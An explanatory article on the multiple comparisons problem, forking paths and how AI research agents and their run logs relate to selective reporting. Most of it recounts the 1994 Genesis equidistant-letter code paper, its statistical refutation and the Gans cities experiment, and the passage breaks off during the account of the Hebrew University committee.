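# Guarding AI research agents against false patterns in large bodies of text and data

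## How a wide search produces false patterns

In statistics, the multiple comparisons problem is that a search that tries many ways of looking at the same data will turn up striking patterns by chance alone. Human researchers have run into it in psychology, in genetics and in the hunt for hidden messages in scripture. Such searches are now also carried out by research agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that plan and run analyses and report findings with little human help. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave such agents a dataset and a hypothesis, for example that soccer referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Without human intervention, each agent cleaned the data, chose variables and a model, wrote the code and turned in a report with a verdict.

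A wide search can produce false patterns in text as well as in tables of numbers. A corpus is a large collection of texts or records that someone searches as a whole, such as every email a company has kept, or the Hebrew text of Genesis, in which a 1994 paper reported coded names. An overseer is the person, team or separate AI system that must decide whether to accept an agent's finding. Both the agent and the overseer need to know whether the search alone could have produced the result.

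### P-values and permutation tests

Analysts usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect and the analysis had been fixed in advance. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in ten tosses, so that result gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. People tend to overlook the condition that the analysis be fixed in advance, but the p-value loses its meaning without it. The American Statistical Association also stresses, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), that a p-value is neither the probability that the hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data.

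The significance level is the threshold below which a p-value counts as statistically significant, and researchers commonly set it at 0.05. A drug trial with a p-value of 0.03 is significant at the 0.05 level but not at 0.01. When there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a test at level 0.05 gives a false positive one time in twenty.

A permutation test gets its p-value by re-pairing the data. Suppose a program scores how closely each of five anonymous letters matches the style of each of five suspects, and someone claims to know which suspect wrote each letter. The test adds up the scores for the claimed pairing and for every other way of assigning one letter to each suspect, 120 pairings in all. If the claimed pairing scores highest, its permutation rank (the fraction of pairings that do at least as well, itself included) is 1/120, or about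 0.008, and this serves as the p-value. With longer lists there are too many pairings to check, so a program takes a random sample. Rafi and Greenland point out in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) that in a randomised experiment the test assumes nothing beyond the randomisation. But it does not protect against an analyst trying several scoring rules before settling on one.

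### The arithmetic of many tests

If there is nothing to find and each of m independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that none of them gives one is 0.95^m, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^m. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) calculates this chance as 23% for an analyst who reports the smallest of five p-values. With 20 tests it is 64%. The smallest p-value shrinks roughly as 1/m, so the smallest from a thousand tests on pure noise is expected to be about 0.001.

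| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive at 0.05 | Average smallest p-value on noise | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The last column gives the simplest repair, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so m tests at level 0.05/m have at most a 0.05 chance of producing any false positive, even if the tests depend on one another. Geneticists who scan the genome for variants linked to a disease use a standard threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. However, a real but modest effect can easily miss such a strict threshold.

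The Bonferroni correction is too strict when tests overlap. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated a researcher who measures two related outcomes and tests each of them and their average. Three independent tests would give at least one false positive 14.3% of the time. The simulated rate was 9.5%, because a fluke in one test tends to appear in the others. The gap is much larger in genetics because people inherit neighbouring variants together. Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues (2008), in *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, proposed counting each block of linked variants as one test. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* used a related method to reduce 7,519,176 variants to 431,896 effective tests, which raised the significance threshold to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

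A null run measures how often a search produces false findings, without requiring a count of the tests. Researchers run the whole search on shuffled or random data, where there is nothing real to find, and record how often it still reports a finding. *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals*, a study of human height with more than 57 million tests on groups of rare variants, ran its entire scan on each of 20 randomly generated traits. The smallest p-value from those 20 scans became the threshold for height. If height were also noise, its scan would have a 1 in 21 chance, close to 5%, of producing the smallest p-value of all 21 scans. Twenty runs give only a rough threshold, because it depends on a single extreme value.

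The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. Someone who wants a list of leads may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and detects 80 of the true ones. At level 0.05, about 45 of the 900 false ones also pass, so 45 of its 125 findings, or 36%, are false. The common way to control this rate is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each a threshold equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times the tolerated rate. The last p-value below its threshold and all those before it count as findings. With 1,000 tests and a tolerated rate of 10%, the first fifty count if the fiftieth is below 0.005, whereas the Bonferroni cutoff at level 0.05 is 0.00005 for every test. For independent tests, this method is proven to keep the false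 discovery rate within the tolerated rate, but the guarantee applies to the list as a whole and does not identify which findings are false.

### Search measured in bits

A logarithmic scale makes it easier to see how much a wide search weakens a result. Rafi and Greenland convert a p-value into bits with the formula s = −log₂(p), which gives the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. A p-value of 0.05 is 4.32 bits, barely more surprising than four heads in a row. Each halving of the p-value adds one bit, so equal steps in p can add very different numbers of bits. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) gives the example that going from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits, while going from 0.94 to 0.91 adds about 0.05.

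Suppose the analyst has k free yes-or-no choices, such as whether to drop outliers or whether to count a name with its title. Each choice doubles the number of possible analyses, so k choices allow 2^k of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by 2^k, which raises the evidence required by k bits. Ten choices allow 1,024 analyses, so a result that needed 4.3 bits (a p-value of 0.05) now needs 14.3 bits (a p-value of about 0.00005).

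Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reached the same rule from a more general starting point. If the combined output of the earlier steps of an analysis fits in k bits, the next step can receive at most 2^k different inputs. If that step goes wrong with probability β on any one of them, it goes wrong with probability at most 2^k × β overall. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, applied this kind of reasoning to p-values when an analyst picks a test after looking at the data. In their measure, the choice of test reveals at most k bits about the data if learning it makes no possible dataset more than 2^k times as probable as before. Dividing the significance level by 2^k then keeps the chance of a false discovery within the intended level.

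One bit per choice is an upper limit. A choice that the analyst makes without any knowledge of the data does not raise the rate of false positives, and a choice between two near-identical analyses raises it very little. Simmons and colleagues simulated the effect of giving a researcher four common freedoms on pure noise: which outcome to report, whether to collect ten more observations per group after a first look, whether to control for gender, and which of three experimental conditions to leave out. Together these raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 60.7%, and at the stricter level from 1% to 21.5%. The second increase amounts to 4.4 bits. If all the options combine freely, there are 72 possible analyses, for which a Bonferroni correction would be 6.2 bits.

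The same psychologists also showed the effect of such freedom with a report in which nothing was made up. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by their dates of birth, with a p-value of 0.040.

### One analysis, many possible ones

The bounds of Dwork and of Rogers correct for what the analyst might have picked, not for how many tests the analyst ran. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken had already made a less formal argument based on this distinction.

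P-hacking means trying or adjusting analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, doubt that researchers regularly do this. If y is the data, φ the analyst's choices and T the test, a p-hacker reports T(y; φ_best(y)), the best of many tests, while an analyst who fixed the choices beforehand reports T(y; φ). They think most researchers do something less visible and report T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on what the data happened to look like. Forking paths are the many defensible choices in an analysis that the analyst could have made differently after seeing the data.

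Running only one test does not help if the researcher chooses it after looking at the data. For example, a researcher compares a drug with a placebo, notices that the gap is wider among men than among women, and tests only the men. If the drug does nothing, that test comes out significant 9.75% of the time, exactly as often as if the researcher had tested both sexes and reported the better result.

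Gelman and Loken give the example of a study comparing how Democrats and Republicans do on a maths problem that concerns either health care or the military. The theory is that context affects performance. Researchers could explain an effect found only in men by saying that men may be more ideological, or one found only in women by saying that women may be more sensitive to context. An effect that appears only in the health-care version would also fit the theory. One scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical ones, and whichever fits the data will look like the obvious one to test. For this reason, Gelman and Loken regret the spread of the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking". Researchers who know that they ran only one analysis see that these terms do not describe what they did, and conclude that their work does not have the problem.

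The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. A later version of the paper, *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), compares two studies from 2013 that looked for effects of the menstrual cycle, one on voting and one on wearing red or pink. Both appeared in the same journal and had similar methods and theories. Yet the two teams excluded different women and counted different days as fertile, and one reported an overall effect while the other reported a difference between single and married women. Each team found a statistically significant result in the comparison it chose. These differences make it hard to believe that theory dictated the choices, though they don't prove that either team would have chosen differently with other data.

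Gelman and Loken accept that it is paradoxical to fault researchers for analyses they never ran, but they attribute the paradox to the p-value, which is a statement about data that might have turned up and did not. They also grant that almost any study involves choices of this kind. The damage is greatest where effects are small and measurements are noisy, and it matters much less where effects and samples are large.

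Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran and how they selected the ones they report. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, answered that this is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on how the researchers would have coded, excluded and analysed other data. This makes a Bonferroni correction hard to apply, because the m in its formula has to cover every analysis that could have led to the report, and even the researchers rarely know that number.

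Two safeguards do not need it. The first is preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before anyone can see the data, so that the choices cannot depend on them. Gelman and Loken think it is practical where new data are easy to collect, but close to meaningless for public records that many people, themselves included, already know well. The second is held-out data, which the analyst keeps out of the search and uses only to test what the search proposed. New data serve the same purpose. The American Scientist version recounts how the psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues found a strong link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white, then repeated the study with a fixed plan and a large new sample. By their first estimate, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but its p-value was 0.59. Held-out data become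 less reliable with repeated use, however. Dwork and colleagues point out that an analyst who checks an idea against them, revises it and checks again is soon fitting the held-out data as well.

A null run doesn't need the number either, as long as the whole search can be repeated, including the choices made along the way. This was easy in the height study because a computer program did the search. A human analyst can't search a hundred shuffled datasets with the same hopes and patience that they brought to the real one.

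### What agents change

Research agents make each analysis much cheaper and faster to run. In an experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A human team needs weeks to try twenty versions of an analysis and will probably remember having tried them. Someone with an agent can run twenty in a morning and read only the one that worked. Bertran and colleagues warn that such abundant evidence encourages selective reporting.

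But because an agent is a program, its operator can record everything it does. Bertran and colleagues kept the code, intermediate outputs and full transcript for each of 4,946 runs. Such a log includes the analyses the agent discarded, so it gives an overseer the count that Wasserstein and Lazar ask for, which human researchers can seldom reconstruct. An overseer can also explore Gelman's harder question, what the analyst would have done with other data, by giving the same agent shuffled data and seeing which analyses it chooses. Both checks require the logs of every run, because if a user deletes nineteen runs and submits one, the remaining log contains no trace of the others.

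## The Genesis code paper of 1994 and its refutation

The critics of the Genesis code paper had no log of the work that led to its result. They had to use the published word lists, some drafts and letters, and an old computer program to judge whether free choices alone could have produced that result.

Claims of hidden patterns in scripture predate the Genesis paper. Around 1908 Ivan Panin presented numerical patterns, mostly multiples of seven, as scientific proof of the Bible's divine inspiration, and Rashad Khalifa later made similar claims about the number 19 in the Quran. McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, write that modest effort is enough to expose the bad statistics in such work. They took the Genesis paper more seriously because it had the form of a carefully designed experiment.

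### Words spelled at equal distances

An equidistant letter sequence is a word whose letters are equally spaced in a text, not counting spaces and punctuation. For example, "chart" contains "cat" with a skip of 2, because every second letter from the c onwards spells it. A k-letter word that starts at position n with a skip of d has its letters at positions n, n + d, n + 2d, ..., n + (k − 1)d. If d is negative, the word runs backwards through the text.

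Starting from the first T in the Hebrew text of Genesis, every 50th letter spells TORH, the Hebrew spelling of Torah. Rabbi Weissmandel found this by eye several decades ago. The pattern is less remarkable than it looks. Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay calculated in *The Torah Codes* (1998) that any given skip between letters should spell this word about three times by chance in a text with the length (78,064 letters) and letter frequencies of Genesis. They counted 56,769 occurrences over all skips.

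In the 1980s Doron Witztum began writing out Genesis as a single block of letters, trying various widths. He noticed that words with related meanings, such as "hammer" and "anvil", sometimes lay close together in the block as equidistant letter sequences. He and Eliyahu Rips, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, knew that anyone who tries enough words will find such clusters in any long text, so they designed a statistical test.

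### The rabbis experiment

Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994), in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, tested whether the names of famous rabbis lie unusually close to their dates of birth or death. The rabbis lived long after Genesis was written, so no human author could have put the information there.

The 1994 paper used 32 rabbis from an encyclopedia of great men of Israel, chosen because their entries were 1.5 to 3 columns long and gave a date of birth or death. For each rabbi, it listed up to 11 names, including nicknames and acronyms. It used only the day and month of each date, written in up to six ways with Hebrew letters, which Hebrew dates use instead of numerals. This gave about 300 name-date pairs.

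A program then measured the distance between the two words in each pair. It looked for both words as equidistant letter sequences with small skips, wound the text around imaginary cylinders of different widths, and scored how close together the words appeared. It repeated the scoring for 124 distorted versions of the words, in which each of the last three spacings could be off by up to two places. The distance is the share of all 125 versions, including the undistorted one, that score at least as well as the undistorted words, so it runs from 1/125 for the closest pairs to 1. The program could not calculate a distance for nearly half of the pairs, mostly because one of the words did not occur in Genesis as an equidistant letter sequence.

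"Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis" then combines the distances into measures of overall closeness. One measure counts the distances of 0.2 or less, and another multiplies all the distances together. The paper calculates each with and without names of the form "Rabbi Abraham", which makes four measures.

The last step was a permutation test, which compared the correct pairing of rabbis and dates with 999,999 random pairings. Among the million pairings, the correct one ranked 5th and 4th on the two product measures, and 453rd and 570th on the two counting measures. The best rank, 4th in a million, equals 0.000004. Multiplying this by four to account for the four measures gave 0.000016, or 1 in 62,500, which most accounts round to 1 in 60,000.

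Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg also ran the same names and dates through six control texts, including the book of Isaiah, several shuffled versions of Genesis and the opening of *War and Peace* in Hebrew. The lowest permutation rank in any of them was 0.21. These controls resemble a null run, except that they reused a finished list of names instead of choosing names afresh for each text. They therefore could not show whether the choice of names had favoured Genesis.

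### Diaconis's requests

The 32 rabbis were the second sample. An earlier draft had used 34 better-known rabbis, those with entries of at least three columns. In 1986 the statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a comparison with randomly shifted dates and for "a fresh experiment on fresh famous people". The authors produced the list of 32 in response and wrote that they had done so "without changing anything else", which was meant to rule out any suspicion that they had fitted the test to the data.

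New data can serve as held-out data only if the analyst has already fixed every choice. The distance formula and the ways of writing dates carried over from the 34 rabbis to the 32, but the new rabbis had different names, and someone had to decide which ones to include.

In 1990 Diaconis also proposed a permutation test that would reduce all the distances between one rabbi's names and another rabbi's dates to a single number, then shuffle the resulting 32-by-32 table. According to McKay and colleagues, the authors ran a different test without Diaconis noticing, and his version gives results hundreds of times weaker. Defenders of the code dispute this account. But in *Brief notes on Gans' Primer*, McKay quotes a recorded interview with Robert Aumann, who handled the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Aumann confirmed that the test in the paper was not the one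 in Diaconis's letter. Diaconis also asked for a third sample, but the authors refused.

The *Proceedings* rejected the paper, and *Statistical Science* published it in 1994. The journal's editor, Robert Kass, introduced it as "a challenging puzzle". He later explained that none of the reviewers believed the finding, but they could not identify the flaw, and nobody the journal asked would take the time for an independent reanalysis. He hoped publication would prompt someone to do one.

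### Where the choices lay

Three years passed before anyone took up the puzzle. In *Madness in the Method*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1999) explain that the work needed mathematicians and programmers to check the calculations, and scholars of Hebrew and the Talmud to find names and date forms that the 1994 paper could have used but did not.

McKay and colleagues first showed how much of the result came from a small part of the data. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most weakened it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One name out of 102 improved the result by a factor of 10, and the five most influential names together improved it by a factor of 860. This happened because the measure was a product, which a few very small distances can dominate. Dropping the best-scoring eighth of the data would weaken a genuine result too, so this does not prove an error, but it does show how few names someone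 would need to pick carefully to get a strong result.

The critics also found a weakness in the permutation test. The rabbis have different numbers of names and dates, so each pairing of rabbis' names with dates produces a different number of word pairs. The correct pairing produces more word pairs than about 98% of the others, for reasons unrelated to the text of Genesis. The critics could not show that this explained the result, and they accepted that something other than chance had produced such a low figure.

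The 1994 paper had more choice in how to write dates than it suggested. Hebrew has at least eight regular date forms, and the paper used three. McKay and colleagues ran the experiment with each form alone and recorded the lowest of the four permutation ranks.

| Date form | Used in 1994? | 34 rabbis | 32 rabbis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May 1st" | Yes | 0.17 | 0.000017 |
| "on May 1st" | Yes | 0.000008 | 0.0088 |
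| "1st of May" | Yes | 0.0061 | 0.0088 |
| "on 1st of May" | No | 0.068 | 0.43 |
| Four forms with other words for "of" | No | 0.28 to 0.71 | 0.046 to 0.62 |
| As printed in the encyclopedia | Partly | 0.071 | 0.28 |

Of the eight ways to write a date that the critics considered, only the three used in the 1994 paper do very well for at least one list. The paper left out the equivalent of "on 1st of May", although the encyclopedia often uses it. Eight forms allow 255 combinations, and among these the paper's combination ranked first on two of the critics' four measures of success, third on another and sixth on the last.

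The names left the most room for choice. A similar list of American presidents could include Kennedy as John F. Kennedy, Jack Kennedy, JFK or Mr. President, and rabbinical literature is just as rich in nicknames, acronyms and alternative spellings. The 1994 paper states only that Shlomo Havlin, a professor of bibliography at Bar-Ilan University, prepared the list with a computer search of a database of rabbinical writings. The list contains fewer than half of the names by which these rabbis were known, although many readers took this description to mean that it was complete. It also includes some names that are not in the database.

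The selection of names was also inconsistent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that the list includes the surname Emden, which its bearer explicitly disowned, but leaves out the surname Chelma on the grounds that nobody used it in that rabbi's lifetime. The mathematician Hillel Furstenberg, who had signed a cautious foreword to a book by Witztum, said in 1997 that there had been "a greater choice of names than one realized".

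### The War and Peace list

In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"*, Bar-Natan and McKay tested whether this freedom was enough to produce the result by trying to create the same effect in a novel. They used the first 78,064 letters of the Hebrew translation, the same text in which the 1994 list had shown no effect. For each rabbi, they listed the permissible names and spellings and favored those that gave good results in that text.

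The list made for *War and Peace* kept 83 of the original names, deleted 20 and added 29. Many of the changes only replaced one valid spelling with another, such as writing Oppenheim with two of the Hebrew letter yod instead of one, or using a different common spelling of Horowitz. The date forms, the distance formula and the permutation test stayed the same. The new list gave a result of one in a million in *War and Peace*, where the correct pairing of names with dates ranked 12th in a run with ten million pairings. It gave nothing of interest in Genesis.

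The demonstration depends on the new list being no worse than the old one. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Bar-Ilan University, examined both lists and saw "no essential difference". A rabbi who inspected them called them "equally appalling". After Witztum criticised individual names, Bar-Natan and McKay produced a revised list that was historically more accurate and closer to the 1994 list. It performed even better in the Tolstoy text.

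Bar-Hillel and colleagues say this proves only that someone could have fitted the 1994 list to Genesis while appearing to follow the rules set by the 34-rabbi list, not that anyone did.

### Counting the choices in bits

A result of 1 in 60,000 is 15.9 bits. Sixteen free yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a certain nickname, allow 2^16 = 65,536 versions of the list. If each version were an independent test on noise, the best of them would reach about 1 in 65,000 on average, which is as good as the published result. The authors had far more than 16 choices, since they could include or leave out each of more than 200 available names.

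This count overstates the chances of a fluke, however, because versions that differ in one name share all their other distances. The *War and Peace* list gives a rough idea of the real rate. It gained about 20 bits from 49 additions and deletions, or 0.4 bits per change, not counting the names that Bar-Natan and McKay considered and left alone. At that rate, the Genesis result would take about 40 changes.

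However, a searcher could find a good list without running thousands of versions. The product measure multiplies the distances, so the searcher can estimate each name's contribution separately. Sixteen such checks are enough to settle 16 choices and get close to the best of the 65,536 lists.

McKay illustrates this with ten rabbis, each with a choice of names that changes the result by a factor of 2. Ten private checks show which option is better for each rabbi, and an official experiment with those options then gives a result of 1 in 10,000. The true figure is about 1 in 10, because the ten choices together improved the result by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. Someone who learned of the ten checks might instead multiply by eleven, the total number of experiments, and get about 1 in 900. This fits the rule of Dwork and colleagues that the correction depends on the information earlier steps reveal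 about the data. A log that records only the number of runs can therefore make a search look much smaller than it was.

### The study of variations

The *War and Peace* list showed that the authors had enough freedom in their choices to produce a result like theirs. McKay and colleagues then looked for signs that someone had used that freedom. They suspected "tuning", by which they meant any process, deliberate or not, that makes choices favour the reported result.

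If the authors made an arbitrary choice without knowing how it would affect the result, changing it should strengthen the result about as often as it weakens it. Suppose an experiment has 20 such choices with two options each. It is reasonable to assume that if two changes each weaken the result, making both also weakens it. Then, for a randomly chosen version of the experiment, the number of single changes that weaken the result behaves like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. It would be 18 or more only about once in 5,000 cases. If almost any small change to an experiment weakens its result, someone therefore probably tuned the choices to strengthen it.

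The critics tried well over a hundred small changes, one at a time, and nearly all of them weakened the result. They used the earliest surviving program, including its half-dozen errors, because the authors had lost their original. Writing the month of Cheshvan in its full form, Marcheshvan, made the permutation rank for the 32 rabbis 51 times worse. None of the 67 other formulas they tried for the closeness of two letter sequences improved the permutation rank for either list.

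"Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis" limited the skips so that each word would occur about ten times, and gave saving computer time as the reason. This limit had no theoretical meaning. Changing it to 2, 5, 15, 20 or 50 occurrences weakened the 32-rabbi result by factors of 310, 20, 2, 7 and 79, respectively. Some other changes would have strengthened the result. For example, trying five cylinder widths per sequence instead of ten would have made it about five times stronger.

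Harold Gans, a former cryptologic mathematician at the US National Security Agency and the code's most thorough defender after Witztum, pointed to another missed opportunity. Counting distances up to 0.5 instead of 0.2 would have made one measure about 7,000 times stronger for the 34 rabbis. McKay replied that 0.2 works better than 0.5 for a group of about 20 rabbis that Rips had described in a lecture around 1985, if the names were similar to those published later. That lecture also casts doubt on the authors' statement that the 34-rabbi experiment was their first.

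#### Direct and indirect tuning

Gans also objected that nobody could have tuned the distance formula or the date forms to the 32 rabbis, because the authors had fixed both before they compiled that list. He is right about direct tuning, in which someone tries several options and keeps the one that works. McKay and colleagues answered that a choice can also look tuned as a side effect.

If a researcher fixes formula A and then selects names that do well under it, some of those names will do less well under formula B. Switching from A to B will therefore weaken the result, even if the researcher never tried B. McKay reports that computer simulations confirm this effect. Bar-Hillel and colleagues write that the *War and Peace* list would show the same pattern, even though its makers had tuned only the names.

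#### Regression to the mean

An extreme result usually becomes less extreme on a second measurement. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain why most changes weakened the result even if nobody had tuned the experiment. McKay and colleagues accept that explanation, but only if the original result was a fluke. If the code is real, the low permutation rank reflects a property of Genesis, and there is no particular reason for a change in an arbitrary detail to raise it. A defender who appeals to regression to the mean therefore has to give up the code and argue that honest authors were very lucky, which has a chance of 1 in 60,000 by their own test.

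Gans had a better explanation. Good researchers would study a few examples of a real phenomenon, build a formula that measures it well, and then test it on new data, so other formulas would naturally do worse. McKay answered that the formula has too many details for anyone to have got them all right from a few examples. Witztum and colleagues had written that varying the details was "unlikely to affect the results substantially". Yoav Rosenberg, who wrote their programs, told the critics that he knew of no such fine-tuning.

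The study of variations is still the least exact part of the refutation. Many of the changes overlap, and the critics chose them, though they say they did so without regard to the outcome. They did not calculate a probability. Witztum later published a reply. When the critics answered it in 2002, they questioned one of their own earlier conclusions, according to their web page, *Statistical Science publishes Bible Codes Refutation*.

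McKay and colleagues also found that the results for the two lists were unusually close. When Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg still mistook the product measure for a probability, they reported 1.29 × 10⁻⁹ for the 34 rabbis and 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ for the 32. McKay and colleagues repeatedly split the 66 rabbis at random into groups of the same sizes. The larger value was typically about 700 times the smaller, and fewer than one split in a hundred gave values as close as the published pair. Even a real code would not produce such close agreement, but adjusting the second list until its result matched the first would. The critics put little weight on this finding because they noticed the coincidence only after seeing the numbers.

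### Compiling the names again

For a more direct test, the critics asked Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history at Tel-Aviv University who had not seen the published lists, to choose the names. They first told him only who the 32 rabbis were and left the choice to his professional judgement. The lowest permutation rank for his names was 0.233. He then did the same for 26 rabbis with shorter entries in the encyclopedia, and the lowest rank was 0.404.

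Next they re-enacted the 1994 experiment. They gave Emanuel the names and spelling rules of the 34-rabbi list and asked him to apply the same practices to a corrected version of the 32-rabbi list, which now had 33 members. The lowest rank was 0.254. Each of these three figures is the best of four measures, so multiplying them by four, as the 1994 paper did, gives values of at least 0.93.

The critics then told Emanuel that he had used the Hebrew article less often than the 34-rabbi list did, and had sometimes shortened "Rabbi" to one letter. He changed some names, and the lowest rank fell to 0.017, or 0.066 after the correction for four measures. No other version came as close to the usual threshold, but the list was no longer fully independent because the critics had intervened. The corrected result is still about 4,000 times weaker than the published one. It weakens further, to 0.108, with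 only the two measures that existed when the 34-rabbi list was made, and Diaconis's version of the test gives 0.647 or 0.743. The method is also unstable, since a few spelling changes that nobody had selected for their effect moved the lowest rank by a factor of 15.

Witztum argued that the critics had run this experiment improperly and that it actually supported the code. The critics rejected this in a 2001 reply.

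For some tests, the critics needed no new choices because they ran both published lists, letter for letter, through the other four books of the Torah. The lowest permutation rank was 0.0046, for the list of 34 rabbis in the Book of Numbers. This was the lowest of 32 results, from two lists, four books and four measures, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.15.

Changes to the text of Genesis were another difficulty, because inserting or deleting one letter destroys every equidistant letter sequence that spans the spot. McKay and colleagues found that deleting ten letters at random weakened the 32-rabbi result by an average factor of 4,000, and deleting 50 eliminated it. Most scholars believe that copyists and editors had changed the spelling of Genesis far more than this before the present text took shape. Gans argued instead that the code is evidence that few such changes happened,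 but that argument only works for someone who already accepts the code.

Kass found the critics' explanation very convincing. In his introduction to the 1999 paper, he compared the case to a clinical trial without a strict protocol and concluded that the 1994 authors' choice of word forms had effectively "tuned" their method to their data.

### The defenders' replies

The defenders' main argument is that Havlin compiled the names independently. Gans says that Witztum and Rips gave Havlin only the list of rabbis, and that Havlin had no way of knowing which names would help the result. If this is true, it is a strong defence, because Havlin could not have fitted the names to a result he couldn't see. Havlin certified in 1996 that he had prepared the lists alone.

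McKay and colleagues looked for evidence from the time that Havlin had prepared the lists of names and found none. The drafts of 1986 and 1987 thank him only for "valuable advices". In his lecture of about 1985, Rips did not mention Havlin and said of the names, "We took every possible variation we could think of." The earliest statement the critics found that Havlin had prepared the lists dates from about 1992. Havlin acknowledged that he had made mistakes, could not always remember his reasons, and might decide some cases differently if he redid the work. None of this proves that he did not compile the names, but the claim that he did so independently relies on statements that the people involved made years later.

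Gans's next argument is that the names followed rules. Two prominent rabbis checked the list and certified that it complied with Havlin's rules. Gans says Bar-Natan and McKay had to break the rules to get their result in *War and Peace*, and concludes that the rules must leave too little freedom for tuning. The critics replied that Havlin first set out these rules in 1996, nine or ten years after the lists, that the 1994 list does not follow them consistently, and that the *War and Peace* list follows them just as well. Gans saw a contradiction, arguing that either the rules were fitted to the list afterwards or the list breaks them, but not both. McKay answered that rules written to suit an existing list are likely to leave exceptions.

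The rabbis' approval does not settle the matter either, because an expert can reasonably approve spelling a name as its bearer did, as other people did, or both ways. Approval of one option does not show how the authors came to choose it. Gans supported a proposal to have a new expert compile the names under Havlin's rules. The mathematician Barry Simon called this a charade, because rules written after the result could already contain the favourable choices. The rules would have been a safeguard if the authors had published them before compiling the 32-rabbi list.

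Gans also argues that tuning would have required a conspiracy that included Witztum, Rips, Havlin, the rabbis who certified the list, and the people behind Gans's own experiment. In that experiment, which a joint committee later retested, the same names scored well with cities in place of dates. McKay calls the conspiracy argument a straw man. The critics never accused Havlin or Gans of fitting the data, and people who approve a finished list need not know how it was made. In McKay's view, one person who knew which choices helped would have been enough. The 1999 paper takes no position on how the tuning happened or whether anyone intended it.

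## The joint committee that retested the Bible code

Gans ran his experiment with cities in 1990. He took the names of all 66 rabbis from the two lists and replaced their dates with the places where they were born and died. He kept the text of Genesis and the permutation test. He first used a slightly different distance formula, then switched to the original one. By his account, which McKay reproduces, the result was 6 in a million. This helped the defenders because names that someone had fitted to a set of dates should not also work with cities. Critics therefore began to suspect the list of cities instead.

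### The list of cities

The list came from Zvi Inbal, a chemist and friend of Witztum who lectured on the codes. European place names can be spelled in many ways in Hebrew letters. Szpiro (2006), in *The Secret Life of Numbers*, cites a twelfth-century rabbi's home town, which could be spelled Regensburg, Regenspurg or Regenspurk. In 1997 critics pointed out that many of Inbal's spellings appeared in neither of the two encyclopedias he had used.

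Inbal then supplied a detailed set of rules, and Gans spent two years checking them. He asked rabbis and other experts about each rule, and none of them called any rule wrong. He and a colleague applied the rules again and got almost the same list and the same result.

This approval proved as little as the rabbis' approval of the 1994 names because, as McKay pointed out, many of the rules were arbitrary. An expert might approve a rule that counts only the correct names of cities, or one that also counts common acronyms. The choice between these rules changed Gans's result by a factor of 60 because of a single word. The rules also left some room for judgement. If an encyclopedia says that a rabbi lived in Paris and died in 1736, for example, someone has to decide whether he died in Paris. Gans and his colleague had both seen Inbal's list before they applied the rules.

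Barry Simon, who chaired the mathematics department at Caltech, was the first to try to repeat the experiment. He paid assistants in Israel to copy the place names exactly as the encyclopedias print them, and the result showed no hint of a code. Witztum later found mistakes in their data. McKay writes in *The rise and fall of the Gans experiment* that correcting them did not improve the result. But Witztum also rejected the design, because he holds that the code uses spellings like those of the Torah, so a test designed by one side was unlikely to persuade the other.

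### Two experiments instead of one

The Hebrew University committee that tried to solve this problem began in 1996, according to *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results* (Aumann and Furstenberg, 2004). If anything, its membership favoured the code. The Panda's Thumb's *Why the "impartial" committee keeps under wraps the results* (2004) quotes Bar-Natan's description of the five members. Robert Aumann, the chair, had pushed for the publication of the 1994 paper. Hillel Furstenberg had signed a letter supporting the research. Eliyahu Rips had co-written the paper, and Isaak Lapides, a chemist, joined at his invitation. Bar-Natan was the only open opponent. Aish HaTorah, a religious organisation that promoted the code, and a leading critic of the code paid for the experts.

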